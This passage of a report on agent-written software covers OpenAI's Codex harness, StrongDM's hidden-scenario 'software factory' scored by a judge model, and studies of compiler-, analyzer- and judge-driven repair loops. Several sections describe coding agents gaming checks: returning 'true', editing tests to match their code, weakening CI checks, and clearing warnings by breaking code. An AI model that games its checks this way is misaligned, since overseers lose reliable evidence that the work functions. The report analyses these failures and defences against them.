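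In its place, the team wrote an AGENTS.md of about 100 lines that serves as a table of contents for a docs folder, which contains design decisions, product specifications, work plans and guidance on matters such as security. Codex opens the documents it needs for the task. It can't use a decision that exists only in a chat thread or someone's head, so the team moves such knowledge into the repository.

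CI also verifies this folder's structure and links, and the build fails if Codex edits one document without updating those linked to it. The build can confirm that someone updated a linked document, but not that the new text is accurate. An agent runs regularly to find documents that no longer match the code and propose corrections.

Documentation still depends on the agent reading and following it. When documentation isn't enough, the team turns the rule into code. Lopopolo's example is a network call that causes an outage because it has no timeout, so the program keeps waiting for an answer. An engineer can have Codex fix the call and add a rule to the reliability document that every network call needs a timeout. Reviewer agents then check new changes against the document. The last step is a linter rule that checks every use of fetch, a standard function for network requests, and fails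 if the call lacks a timeout and a retry. Agents can update the older calls to comply.

Lopopolo admits to having fixed such bugs without doing anything to prevent the next one. The linter applies the rule every time, but it can't check whether a 30-second timeout is sensible or whether a request is safe to repeat. For example, retrying a payment may charge the customer twice.

### Golden principles

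Codex copies patterns it finds in the repository, including bad ones, so poor solutions spread. The team used to spend every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop", and could not keep up. It then wrote a set of "golden principles", which are opinionated, mechanical rules for keeping the code consistent.

One principle is to use shared packages instead of writing a new helper function each time. If ten files each contain their own code for limiting simultaneous requests, a correction has to be made ten times instead of once. But a fault in shared code affects every file that uses it.

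Another principle forbids guessing the shape of data. Code must check data when it enters the program or use a typed library that defines its form. Suppose an outside service sends a price as the text "12.50" and the agent assumes it is a number. In JavaScript, adding 5 produces the text "12.505". A check on entry would reject the text or convert it before any calculation. The team requires the check but lets Codex choose the tool.

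Background Codex tasks regularly scan the repository for code that departs from the principles, update a file that grades each part of the application, and open small pull requests with fixes. Lopopolo says a person can review most of these in under a minute, after which they merge automatically. According to Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), a person gives each proposal a thumbs up or down, and the next run takes this into account. Lopopolo compares the clean-up to paying off a high-interest loan in small instalments.

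### The case for few merge gates

The repository has few gates that can block a merge. Pull requests are short-lived, and when a test fails intermittently, the team often runs it again instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more code than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." Each engineer produced three to five large pull requests a day, and while these sat open for human review, other changes to the same files caused merge conflicts.

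The argument depends on how the time spent on review compares with the harm from the faults it catches. Suppose a human review takes the team half an hour per change, including the delay, and catches a fault in one change out of 20. The team then spends ten hours on review for each fault caught. That is too much if an agent can repair a typical fault in a few minutes after the merge, but it is worthwhile if the fault exposes customers' invoices, because fixing the code later does not make the invoices private again.

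Several features of the project made corrections easier. The application had internal users and a few outside testers, and the team did not deploy each change automatically. Code merged after few checks, but a person still created each release, and a human-approved smoke test, a quick check that the main functions work, had to pass before distribution. Lopopolo's team also had no internal limits on its use of OpenAI's models. Lopopolo recommends using a billion tokens a day, which Latent Space estimates would cost roughly $2,000 to $3,000. Lopopolo estimates that about a third of the team's tokens go on work in CI.

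The argument would not hold for code that moves money, deletes records or goes live as soon as it merges. Lopopolo says the approach would be irresponsible for a team with low output. The argument also weakens when somebody else has to make the correction. The online publication Every quotes Tang, whose team looks after data infrastructure at OpenAI, on what happens when colleagues' AI-built apps break down: "Nobody owns it anymore except us."

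Even inside the repository, a bad pattern takes more work to correct the longer it stays, because Codex may copy it before the clean-up finds it. The policy of few gates therefore depends on frequent clean-up. Rerunning a test until it passes can also let real faults through, just as repeated submissions can get faulty code past a judge model. An intermittent failure may come from a badly written test, but it may also come from a real fault that appears only under certain timing.

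The agents also write the CI configuration and the linters that check their work. The Claude Code team always requires human approval for changes to its CI files, but Lopopolo's post mentions no such requirement. An agent that can edit a check could get its code through by weakening the check.

### Behaviour, defects and age

Böckeler (2026) responded to the post within a week in *Harness Engineering*. She found that all of its measures concerned internal quality and maintainability, and that none verified that the software does what it should. She also pointed out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Her first criticism is a little too broad, because the post describes Codex operating the application through a browser, reproducing a bug, and recording videos before and after the repair. Codex can also read the application's logs and timings, so an engineer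 can ask for a startup time below 800 milliseconds. But the agent that made the change then also judges whether it works.

The team later reported that it had invested heavily in automated tests (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026, *Open-source spec para sa Codex orchestration*). In *How PMs ship 100K lines of code at OpenAI*, Lopopolo recounts how a new engineer, formerly a product manager, noticed that the repository had no list of the product's features. Codex compiled one from the code for people to review, and agents now operate the application and check that its most important functions work. These checks should catch a function that stops working. But because the list records what the software does, a feature that was wrong from the start is listed as correct unless a person notices.

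Tests that an agent writes can also be weaker than they look. In Böckeler's app, the tests ran every statement in one file. She then used mutation testing, in which a program makes small deliberate changes to the code to see whether any test fails, and the tests missed 13 of the changes in that file. Her *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), published the month before these experiments, concluded that a passing suite of AI-written tests does not yet justify less supervision or manual testing.

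Lopopolo's post doesn't report a defect rate, the share of changes reverted or the number of incidents, whereas Anthropic published how its revert share changed. Lopopolo has described one failure in detail. The team's designer used Codex to build a scheduling feature before the engineers had written down enough of their requirements, and its parts were so entangled that the team removed it. Afterwards, the team had the designer build interfaces without working back ends, to test ideas before engineers committed to them.

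The team's main published measure is output, and the figures are uncertain. The original post gives an average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, while Tessl reports a rise from 3.5 to 70 per engineer per week. If the starting figure was per day, it equals 17.5 per five-day week, which makes the rise fourfold rather than twentyfold. Better models also account for some of the rise. Lopopolo told Latent Space that output went from about 3.5 a day to between five and ten when GPT-5.2 arrived, with no other work on the repository.

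Lopopolo warns other teams not to expect the same results without a similar investment, and this repository was built for agents from its first day. Böckeler doubts that adding such checks to an old, irregular codebase would always be worth the effort. She compares it to running a static analyzer on such code for the first time and getting an overwhelming number of alerts. The team also doesn't know whether the architecture of a codebase written entirely by agents will stay coherent over years, since the oldest code in the repository was less than six months old when Lopopolo published the post.

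## StrongDM's software factory: hidden scenarios scored by a model, with no human review

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI made human review optional, but an AI team at StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to companies' servers and applications, banned it. According to *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), the team's two rules are that people may not write code or review it. Justin McCarthy, then StrongDM's chief technology officer, founded the team in July 2025 with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan. He had noticed that, from the October 2024 revision of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 onwards, long runs of agent edits tended to improve a program. With earlier models, errors had accumulated until the program collapsed.

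According to StrongDM's *Factory*, people still state what the software should do and correct the system as a whole. Agents write the code, run it and revise it until it passes, and the team calls the whole arrangement a software factory. StrongDM's *Techniques* compares the code to the weights of a machine-learning model, which engineers judge by the model's outputs because reading the weights would tell them little. Lopopolo's team took nearly the opposite view and wrote linters to control the code's internal structure.

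The method is expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day on tokens per engineer has room for improvement. Simon Willison, a software developer who visited the team in October 2025, puts that at $20,000 a month in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (2026) and finds the approach far less interesting at that price. In February 2026, he also wrote in a Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage that StrongDM did not yet build its core product this way.

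### Why ordinary tests failed

The agents did not get far until the team added tests, and then they began to take shortcuts. McCarthy's example is code that simply returns "true". Suppose a function decides whether a user may open a document, and the only test checks that an accountant can open the budget. This version passes:

```
def can_open(user, document):
    return True
```

It also lets everyone in the company open every document. A second test, with a user who should be refused, would expose the fault. But an agent that can read both tests can write code that recognizes those two users, and an agent that can edit the tests can change them to match its code.

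The team therefore replaced tests with "scenarios", which describe how a user gets something done from start to finish. Willison traces the term to the software tester Cem Kaner's work of 2003. In a scenario for access software, a new accountant might appear in the staff directory, ask for the budget in Slack, get access once a manager agrees, and lose it when they leave the company. The function above would fail this scenario at the last step.

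McCarthy says the team often stores scenarios outside the codebase, where the coding agent cannot see them. The idea comes from machine learning, where researchers keep a "holdout set" of examples out of training to test a model on unfamiliar cases. Willison compares the practice to hiring an outside team of testers. Because McCarthy says only "often", it is unclear how many scenarios the agents can see.

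### Copies of Slack and Okta

The accountant's scenario needs a staff directory, a chat service and a document store. Live services limit requests, charge for them and may treat many simulated users as an attack. So the team had agents build working copies of Okta, which manages employees' logins, and of Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. The team calls these copies the Digital Twin Universe. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour against them, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in a real service, and can replay each scenario under the same conditions.

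As Willison understood it, the team gave an agent a service's public documentation and had it write a self-contained program that answered requests the same way. Taylor later explained that the standard was compatibility with the popular public client libraries, which developers use to connect their programs to a service, so a library written for the real Slack should work unchanged with the copy. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team then compares each copy with the live service until it finds no more differences in behaviour.

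One commenter on Hacker News objected that this only moves the problem, since a wrong copy makes the test results wrong too. A former StrongDM customer doubted that anyone could keep such copies in step with the originals. The comparison with the live service answers the first objection well, because Slack's behaviour does not depend on a model's output. However, the comparison covers only the behaviour somebody thought to try, and the team has to repeat it whenever the service changes.

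### The satisfaction score

Much of the team's software contains agents, so the same request can produce different results on different runs. A fixed expected answer is therefore often of little use, and a language model judges the runs instead. McCarthy defines satisfaction as the fraction of observed runs, across all scenarios, that would likely satisfy the user. If the team runs 100 scenarios ten times each and the judge accepts 820 of the 1,000 runs, satisfaction is 82%.

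That figure is the share of runs the judge accepted, which differs from the share that were good. Let *s* be the true share of good runs, *a* the chance that the judge accepts a good run, and *b* the chance that it accepts a bad one. Good runs contribute *sa* to the score and bad runs contribute (1 − *s*)*b*, so

observed satisfaction = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*.

McCarthy's post gives no error rates for the judge, so the values here are purely illustrative: *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.30.

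| True share of good runs | Observed satisfaction |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 60% | 69% |
| 0% | 30% |

If the true share falls from 80% to 60%, the score falls only from 82% to 69%. Each one-point change in the true share moves the score by *a* − *b*, or 0.65 of a point. Software that never works would still score 30%.

A team that knows the two error rates can reverse the distortion, with the same formula that epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

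*s* = (observed − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

For a score of 69%, this gives 0.39 / 0.65, or 60%. To find *a* and *b*, people have to judge a sample of runs and compare their verdicts with the model's. StrongDM could do this without breaking its rule, because people would be assessing behaviour, not code.

The sample needs to be large. Suppose people identify 50 bad runs and find that the judge accepted 15 of them. The estimate of *b* is 30%, but the real rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 44%. Even if the team knew *a* exactly, a score of 69% could mean a true share from about 49% to 66%. Running thousands more scenarios an hour would not narrow that range, because the uncertainty is in the estimate of *b*.

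The error rates can also change. The coding agent revises its work until the judge accepts it, which favors faults that the judge tends to miss. If *b* rose from 0.30 to about 0.63 while the true share fell from 80% to 60%, satisfaction would stay at 82%. The team would therefore have to repeat the human check on recent runs, particularly after it changes either model.

An average also gives serious failures no more weight than minor ones, which matters more for security software than for most. If a customer requests somebody else's invoice in one of 200 equally frequent scenarios, and the request succeeds every time, even a perfect judge would lower the score by only half a percentage point, the same as for a clumsy Slack message. The team can avoid this by requiring certain scenarios to pass on every run, whatever the average.

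### What hiding the scenarios solves

Two days after McCarthy's post, Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) called using a model as judge circular, because the model that writes the code and the model that judges it may share blind spots. A human tester's assumptions differ from the programmer's, and that difference exposes faults. The difference shrinks when models fill both roles, and more varied tests cannot fully make up for that. The commentary also predicts that agents will find subtler ways to satisfy the judge than returning "true".

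McCarthy's post already gives StrongDM's answer to the part of the objection about gaming, which is that hidden scenarios are less vulnerable to cheating. An agent can't edit a scenario it has no access to, or tailor its code to the particular users in it.

Hiding the scenarios doesn't remove blind spots that the coding model and the judge share, which can cause failures even when neither model cheats. If an accountant transfers to marketing, the coding model might grant access to the marketing files but fail to revoke access to the budget. The judge might then accept the run because the record shows that an employee asked for files and promptly received them.

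A person could close this gap by writing into the scenario that the accountant must not be able to open the budget after the transfer. The judge could then check a stated fact, and a program could check it more reliably by trying to open the file in the copy of Google Drive. It is unclear to what extent StrongDM's scenarios include such facts. According to the company's blog, humans define the scenarios that its system has to handle, but a caption in McCarthy's post describes a tool for curating "synthetic" scenarios, which suggests that models draft at least some of them.

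Even the protection against gaming is weaker than the comparison with a holdout set implies. Researchers try to save a holdout set for the final measurement because each decision based on it leaks some information about it. StrongDM's *The Principles* describes a loop that feeds results back and runs until the holdout scenarios "pass (and stay passing)", so the hidden scenarios influence the code. Sigil's *Dark Factory*, the documentation of a small project with a similar design, describes limiting this leak by telling the agent only whether each hidden step passed or failed. An agent can still reach a pass by trial and error over many rounds, so an unbiased final score needs a second set of scenarios that the loop never uses.

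Requiring scenarios to keep passing protects against random errors by the judge. If the judge accepts a bad run 30% of the time, independently on each run, the chance that it accepts five in a row is about 0.2%. But if the judge misinterprets what a scenario requires, it makes the same mistake on every run, and further passes add no evidence that the software works.

Using different models to build and to test could make their mistakes overlap less, as paddo's logs of second reviews suggested. StrongDM did this for a time, according to its *Weather Report* (2026), a public log of the models the team uses for each role. In April 2026, the team used OpenAI's gpt-5.3-codex by default to write code and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to orchestrate quality assurance. On 4 June it moved quality assurance to OpenAI's gpt-5.5, calling it "good enough there", and recommended the same model as the default everywhere.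 The log doesn't list the model that judges satisfaction, so outsiders cannot tell whether the judge and the builder are related. It does list a model for security review, most recently Opus 5.5. The team's rule allows this because it bans only human reviewers.

The Stanford commentary also raises concerns about customers. If an access system fails because of an error that no human saw, it is unclear whether the engineers, the model's provider or the seller is liable. There is also no industry standard for a sufficient satisfaction score. To interpret a score of 82%, a buyer would also need the judge's error rates and the list of scenarios.

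### Outcomes since February 2026

The factory has produced software that other people can use. StrongDM's *Products* lists CXDB, which stores agents' conversation histories; StrongDM ID, an identity service for people and agents; and Attractor, the team's coding agent. By Willison's count, CXDB had about 32,000 lines of code at its release, while Attractor's repository had no code, only three specification documents for other people's agents to build from. These releases are evidence that the method can produce substantial programs, but without defect rates, incident counts or satisfaction scores, it is hard to judge how reliable those programs are.

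The security company Delinea completed its purchase of StrongDM on 5 March 2026, according to *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* (Ordman, 2026). Willison had heard that the deal was about the core business, so it was hardly a judgment on the factory. According to a speaker profile on Sched, McCarthy now runs Diffusion, a company that builds software factories for "high-consequence settings". The log of models was still being updated on 28 September.

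Two weeks after the purchase, Delinea and the security-key maker Yubico announced a product that requires a person to approve high-risk steps, such as production deployments, by signing with a physical key (Yubico, 2026). The companies offer it to customers, and they do not say in the announcement that StrongDM's own factory uses it. The signature proves that a particular person approved the release, though that person may not have read any of the code.

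The most informative outcome comes from another company, HumanLayer, which stopped human code review in July 2025 and let agents ship straight to production. ZenML's *Engineering the Software Factory* reports that the codebase deteriorated and outages followed. According to Osmani (2026), in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, the trial lasted about four months, and people then had to find the problems through painstaking manual debugging.

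HumanLayer's co-founder Dex Horthy blames the way developers train coding models. According to PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?*, he argues that training rewards code that passes its tests and doesn't penalize making the codebase harder to maintain. This is a risk for StrongDM, which treats code as opaque, because its satisfaction score measures how the software behaves today and can stay high for months while each change becomes harder to make. But HumanLayer's trial is more a warning about unread code than a test of StrongDM's design, since it began with the models of mid-2025 and the accounts of it mention neither hidden scenarios nor simulated services.

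Osmani would let a loop run without anyone reading its code only if its check takes few resources, runs often and is hard to fake. He would keep people reading wherever a mistake has serious consequences and only a person can catch it. StrongDM's scenarios run often and are harder to fake than tests in the codebase. But Osmani's first example of code that people should keep reading is the login system, which is close to what StrongDM sells.

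## Experiments on correction loops driven by compilers, tests and static analyzers

StrongDM's loop depends on a model's verdict, but compilers, tests and static analyzers can also drive a loop. In many experiments, a program sends these tools' findings back to a model, which tries to repair the code. The reported gains are often large, but they tend to shrink when researchers measure them with something other than the tool that guided the repairs.

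### The steps of a loop, and when to stop

Most correction loops follow these steps:

1. A model generates code from a request.
2. A controlling program runs the checks.
3. If a check fails, the program sends the code and the findings back to the model.
4. The model revises the code.
5. The program reruns all the checks, including those that passed before, because a revision can cause a regression, meaning that it breaks something that used to work. The program then keeps the revision or restores the earlier version.
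6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until a stopping rule applies.

According to *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026), a security report that points to a concrete location often leads to a small, local repair. A vague report tends to produce edits across many files, and later rounds then have to undo the side effects.

The obvious rule is to stop the correction loop when every check passes, but the model may have fitted the code to the checks without solving the problem. In an experiment in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), a loop showed models the generated tests that their patches had failed. Of 22 patches that the loop repaired, 14 still failed the hidden tests.

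Some code never passes, so a loop also needs a limit on the number of rounds. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann et al., 2026) tested four repair tools and a simple chat-style loop with three inexpensive models, allowing up to ten repairs. The first three or four repairs brought most of the gain, and after five to seven the gain was close to zero. If the limit is too low, the loop stops when one more round would have fixed the code, but extra rounds cost more and give the model more chances to damage it. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025), three successive rounds of self-correction improved security by 6.0, 1.7 and 1.0 percentage points, and the later rounds occasionally undid earlier repairs. The pipeline has to block code that still fails at the limit or pass it to a person.

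A loop can also stop when a round brings no improvement, but it may then quit during a temporary setback. Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, tracked security checks on cloud configuration files through up to five repairs. Of the checks that a revision broke, 37% passed again later, usually after the next round. But in 28% of the sequences, at least one check switched back and forth between passing and failing, so a loop may seem to make progress while it alternates between two faulty versions. Keeping the best version so far, instead of the latest, limits the harm under any of these stopping rules.

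### Five loops in LLMLOOP

*LLMLOOP* (Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that puts Java code through five loops. The first compiles the code and returns the type and location of each error. The second runs the tests that came with the task and returns any failures, with a trace of the calls that led to each one. The third runs PMD, a static analyzer with more than 400 rules against flaws such as unused variables and empty error handlers.

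The fourth loop creates more tests, either with the model or with EvoSuite, a program that searches for inputs that run as much of the code as possible. When a model-written test fails, the model may change the code, the test or both, so it can make the test pass without fixing a real bug. The fifth loop uses mutation testing, as Böckeler did on her own app. It makes deliberate changes to the code and prompts the model to strengthen the tests that miss them.

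Ravi and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini ten times on each of the 164 Java problems in HumanEval-X, a benchmark of short programming tasks. They let the correction loops use each problem's example tests and checked whether the answers were correct with separate hidden tests.

| Stage | Problems solved, mean of ten runs | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Single call, no feedback | 117.5 | |
| After the compilation loop | 125.3 | +7.8 |
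| After the example tests | 130.4 | +5.1 |
| After static analysis | 130.5 | +0.1 |
| After model-written tests | 132.5 | +2.0 |
| After EvoSuite tests | 132.6 | +0.1 |

The compiler and the example tests account for about 85% of the improvement. Static analysis with PMD added almost nothing to correctness, but many of its rules concern code quality, which the hidden tests do not measure. EvoSuite generates tests from what the code already does, so even an incorrect program passes them.

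The headline result uses a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts at a problem passes all the tests. If *c* of *n* attempts succeed, the usual estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With ten attempts, pass@10 is simply the share of problems solved at least once. LLMLOOP reached 90.24%, or 148 problems, against 76.22%, or 125 problems, for a single call without feedback. A team that has to ship one version can't look at the hidden tests to choose the best of ten, so pass@1 is closer to what it would get. That figure rose from 71.65% to 80.85%.

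The comparison did not give both methods the same number of model calls. The baseline made one call per attempt, while LLMLOOP could retry up to five times in each loop. LLMLOOP also starts by default at temperature 0, which makes a model's output nearly the same every time, and raises the temperature when errors persist. If the baseline ran at that default, its ten attempts were nearly identical, which would explain why they solved only 7.5 more problems than one attempt on average. A fairer baseline would make the same number of calls as LLMLOOP, vary its attempts, and use the example tests to choose among them. Kadam has since compared correction methods at equal numbers of calls.

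Feedback can also look effective because the first prompt omitted useful information. Kiecker and colleagues ran one code-generation tool with and without the tests in its first prompt. The first repair raised the share of completed tasks almost tenfold on average when the prompt omitted the tests, but by less than 5% when it included them. A team that already has the tests can therefore get much of the benefit by including them in the first prompt, although this also makes it easier for the model to write code that fits only those tests.

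### Static analyzers as guide and as measure

LLMLOOP measured only correctness, while other loops also target security. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (Blyth, Licorish and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote Python for 470 security-sensitive tasks and then revised its code for up to ten rounds. Bandit checked the code for security weaknesses, and Pylint checked it for likely errors and poor style. In each round, the loop selected some of their findings, favoring the serious ones, and inserted each next to the code it concerned.

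The loop gave each finding a weight, from 3 for a style problem to 30 for a severe security problem, and scored every version as minus the sum of its weights. A version that failed any test scored minus infinity. The loop kept a revision only if it scored at least as high as the previous version. When the loop handled two findings per round, the share of programs with a Bandit finding fell from 45% to 13%, and the share that passed their tests rose from 37% to 47%.

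This acceptance rule does not protect programs that already fail their tests. If both the old and the new version fail, both score minus infinity, and the loop keeps the one with fewer or less serious findings. The model could therefore clear a warning by breaking the code in a new way. About 63% of the programs failed their tests at the start, and more than half still failed at the end.

One of the examples in the study illustrates the danger. GPT-4o had written a function that counts the rows in a database table, and Bandit warned that an attacker could insert commands through the table's name. The model changed the query as follows:

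```
# before
query = f"SELECT COUNT(*) FROM {table_name}"

# after
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

A placeholder like this question mark is the standard way to pass user-supplied values safely. But SQLite, the database in the example, does not accept a placeholder for a table name, so the new query fails on every call, and the function catches the error and returns nothing. Blyth and colleagues present the revision as resolving two findings, but it would fail a test that counted the rows in a real table.

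The same two analyzers, Bandit and Pylint, guided this loop and measured its success. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, tested how much this overlap matters. They applied four analyzer-guided methods to three models, using 73 Python tasks that tend to trigger analyzer warnings. In all 12 comparisons, guidance significantly raised the share of programs that worked and had no warnings. On an independent measure, guidance produced a significant gain in working, secure programs in only 2 of the 12, both with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the most capable of the three models.

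The independent measure was a judge model, and security is hard to label. Two human experts agreed with each other on 66% of 50 sampled programs, and the judge agreed with each of them slightly more often. On another benchmark, which tests security by running the code, the analyzers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure, so a loop that relies on their reports could not repair the faults they missed.

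Lunghi and colleagues also tested "Steering", a feedback method that requires less output than a conventional analyzer loop. It runs the analyzer after every line, and when a warning appears, it deletes the code from that line onwards, adds the warning to the prompt and lets the model continue. With DeepSeek, this raised the share of working, secure programs from 52.5% to 64.4% and used 1.7 times as much output as a single unguided attempt. A conventional analyzer loop reached 66.2% but used 9.8 times as much. A loop in which the model criticized its own code without any analyzer reached 63.5%, so much of the gain did not require static analysis.

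False alarms did more harm to the models' code than they usually do to a developer's, because a developer can ignore them, while the models usually acted on them. The web servers in *BaxBench* have to accept connections on all network addresses so that the tests can reach them, but one analyzer rule warns against this setting. The Steering prompt told the models to follow a recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task, yet they removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, which can leave the server unreachable. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out such warnings before they reach the model.

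*Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) describes a pipeline for finding and repairing vulnerabilities right after a model writes code. One model call generates a program, and a second reviews it for weaknesses. The pipeline then gives the model background on each weakness, such as real vulnerabilities of the same type and advice on safe Python, and the model repairs its code once. In a second version, the repair prompt also includes findings from Bandit and from CodeQL, an analyzer that can trace data through a program.

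Surikov ran both versions ten times with each of four Claude models, for 80 runs. Each run covered 26 requests that invite nine types of weakness. The first version cut the average number of analyzer findings per program by 42%, from 1.34 to 0.78, and the second cut it by 57%. The 42% is the stronger evidence because Bandit and CodeQL were used only to measure those repairs, whereas in the second version the models had already seen the findings they would be scored on.

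Depending on the model and the version, 15% to 22% of the repairs introduced at least one new type of finding. The pipeline rescans repaired code only to measure the result, so it does not send these new findings back for another repair. Surikov did not test whether the repaired programs still worked, so a model could have removed a warning by removing the feature. The name "just-in-time" describes an aim, since Surikov processed the requests in batches and left use inside a code editor or CI to future work.

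### One repair through the gates of IaC-Guard-V

Many companies describe their servers, networks and permissions in text files, which a tool such as Terraform reads to set up the real ones. These files, known as infrastructure as code, usually have no unit tests, so a correction loop has to rely on scanners. Chauhan (2026), in *IaC-Guard-V*, collected 70 faulty files from the test suite of Checkov, one such scanner. Fifty were for Terraform and 20 for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. Three models tried to repair each file with each of three methods, for a total of 630 runs.

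A repair counts as verified if the file still has valid syntax, the original finding is gone, and no new finding has appeared.

One of the Terraform files is a template for launching Amazon servers, and it leaves their disks unencrypted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first responded by turning off the setting that gives each server a public internet address. The file passed the first gate because its syntax was valid. It failed the second because Checkov still reported the unencrypted disks. The loop sent the model the original file, the failed repair, the result of each gate and Checkov's output. The second attempt added the missing setting:

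```
root_block_device {
  encrypted = true
}
```

This time the repair passed because the syntax was valid, the encryption finding was gone and there were no new findings. A hurried reviewer might have approved the first attempt, since removing a public address looks like a security improvement. But the gates don't check whether the servers still work. If the model had encrypted the disks and also removed a public address that the servers needed, the repair would have passed all three gates.

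The share of Terraform repairs that passed every gate was as follows:

| Model | One attempt, generic prompt | One attempt, prompt names the rule | Loop, up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% |

Every Terraform repair had valid syntax, so a syntax check alone would have accepted them all, but only 32% to 50% of the single attempts passed the other gates. The generic prompt did not say which fault to fix, which made the second gate harder to pass, yet the prompt that named the rule did worse. Chauhan suggests that naming the rule narrowed the model's attention to one part of the file, and that the required output format caused errors. On the Kubernetes files, both Claude models passed every time with every method, while Maverick's pass rate rose from 45% with the generic prompt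 to 100% with the loop.

The loop had up to three attempts and the other methods had one, so this comparison did not match the number of calls either. Still, the timing of the repairs suggests that the feedback itself helped. Opus fixed 17 of the 50 Terraform files on its first attempt, 28 more on its second and one on its third. The models ran at temperature 0, so repeating the same prompt would probably have produced much the same answer. Feedback occasionally made results worse. With Sonnet, the loop failed on three files that the generic prompt had fixed, although it fixed 15 others that the generic prompt had not.

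Checkov both guided and graded these repairs, as Bandit and Pylint did for Blyth and colleagues. The 92% therefore measures how often Opus's repairs passed Checkov's checks, and a different scanner or a person might accept fewer of the files.

### When repeated revision makes code less secure

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, found that repeated revision added vulnerabilities. They began with ten samples of C and Java code in which analyzers and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. GPT-4o produced 400 versions by revising each sample ten times under each of four kinds of prompt, which asked for speed, new features, better security or just "better" code.

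After five rounds, the number of critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%. The original samples had none, so the percentage presumably compares the fifth round with the first. Vulnerabilities of all kinds rose from an average of 2.1 per sample in the first rounds to 6.2 in the last three. Requests for new features led to the most vulnerabilities (158), but even requests for better security led to 38. In one sample, a request for speed caused the model to remove a check on memory limits in the first round. By the seventh, the code used memory after releasing it in several places.

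The most important difference from the other experiments is that this loop had no outside check. Shukla and colleagues ran analyzers and reviewed the code by hand after every round, but only to measure it. They never sent the findings to GPT-4o or rejected a revision. The model received its latest code with another request to improve it, so a fault from one round became part of the next round's starting point.

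The studies differ in two other ways. Chauhan's models had a security fault to repair, whereas most of the prompts in the other study asked for something other than security. Chauhan's files were also all faulty to begin with, so they could improve, while code with no known vulnerabilities can only stay the same or get worse on this measure. Comparing the studies therefore cannot show how much of the damage an outside check would have prevented.

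Agyekum and Santos designed their study as a partial replication with automated checks in the loop. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote Terraform files for 458 tasks, and Checkov and Terraform's own validator returned findings for up to five rounds. The average share of security checks passed rose from 73.2% to 83.1% by the third round, reached 83.4% in the fourth and fell to 82.6% in the fifth. These averages cover a changing set of files, because a file leaves the loop once it passes every check, but there was no overall decline like the one in Shukla and colleagues' experiment.

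However, in 13.8% of the 5,968 repair sequences, at least one check passed and then failed after a later revision. Many of these cases are ambiguous, because one check can apply to several parts of a file and pass for some while failing for others. When Agyekum and Santos counted only checks that went from passing everywhere to failing everywhere, the figure fell to 3.3%. This stricter count can miss real failures in one part of a file, so the true rate probably lies between the two. Revisions that broke a check changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for other revisions, which is a reason to ask for small repairs.

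Chen, Bian and colleagues (*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, 2026) came closest to isolating the effect of the check. They gave GPT-5-Nano the same kinds of request as Shukla and colleagues, for ten rounds on each of 24 small programs, and varied the check that a revision had to pass. The static analyzer Semgrep counted serious vulnerabilities, and a separate judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, looked for security faults that analyzers miss.

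| Gate on each revision | Ended with more serious Semgrep findings | Ended with more faults found by the judge model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Semgrep | 0% | 20.8% |
| Tests and Semgrep | 0% | 12.5% |
| Full system | 0% | 2.1% |

The Semgrep gate stopped every increase that Semgrep could detect, but it did not reduce the hidden faults. In one case, a user asked the model to simplify some code, and it deleted the function that validated user input. The database queries still used placeholders, so neither Semgrep nor CodeQL reported a problem. Chen and colleagues conclude that an analyzer gate can make hidden damage worse. But with 96 sequences per method, the difference between 20.8% and 12.5% is only eight sequences, which could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that the gate did not protect against faults outside its rules.

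The full system adds a gate that lists, before each revision, the functions and patterns that protect the program, such as input validation and permission checks, and rejects a revision that removes an essential one. The system also limits the size of each change and gives the model the reasons earlier attempts failed. The judge model checked for missing defenses, which the gate is designed to preserve, so the measure favors the full system somewhat. The full system completed only 77% of the requested revisions, while the version with no gate completed all of them.

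## Experiments on correction loops scored by a judge model

Tests and static analyzers find only faults that somebody has written a test or rule for. A judge model can compare any code with any request, so a team can use one to run a correction loop on code it has no other way to check. The team can use the judge's output to stop the loop, direct the coding model's changes, and measure how much the code has improved.

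### Why a judge should not grade its own loop

*RubricRefine* (2026) describes a loop in which one judge model scores a program from 1 to 10 against a checklist, marks each item as passed or failed, and identifies what to revise. The loop ends when a version scores 10, further rounds stop helping or the budget runs out. It then returns the version with the highest score.

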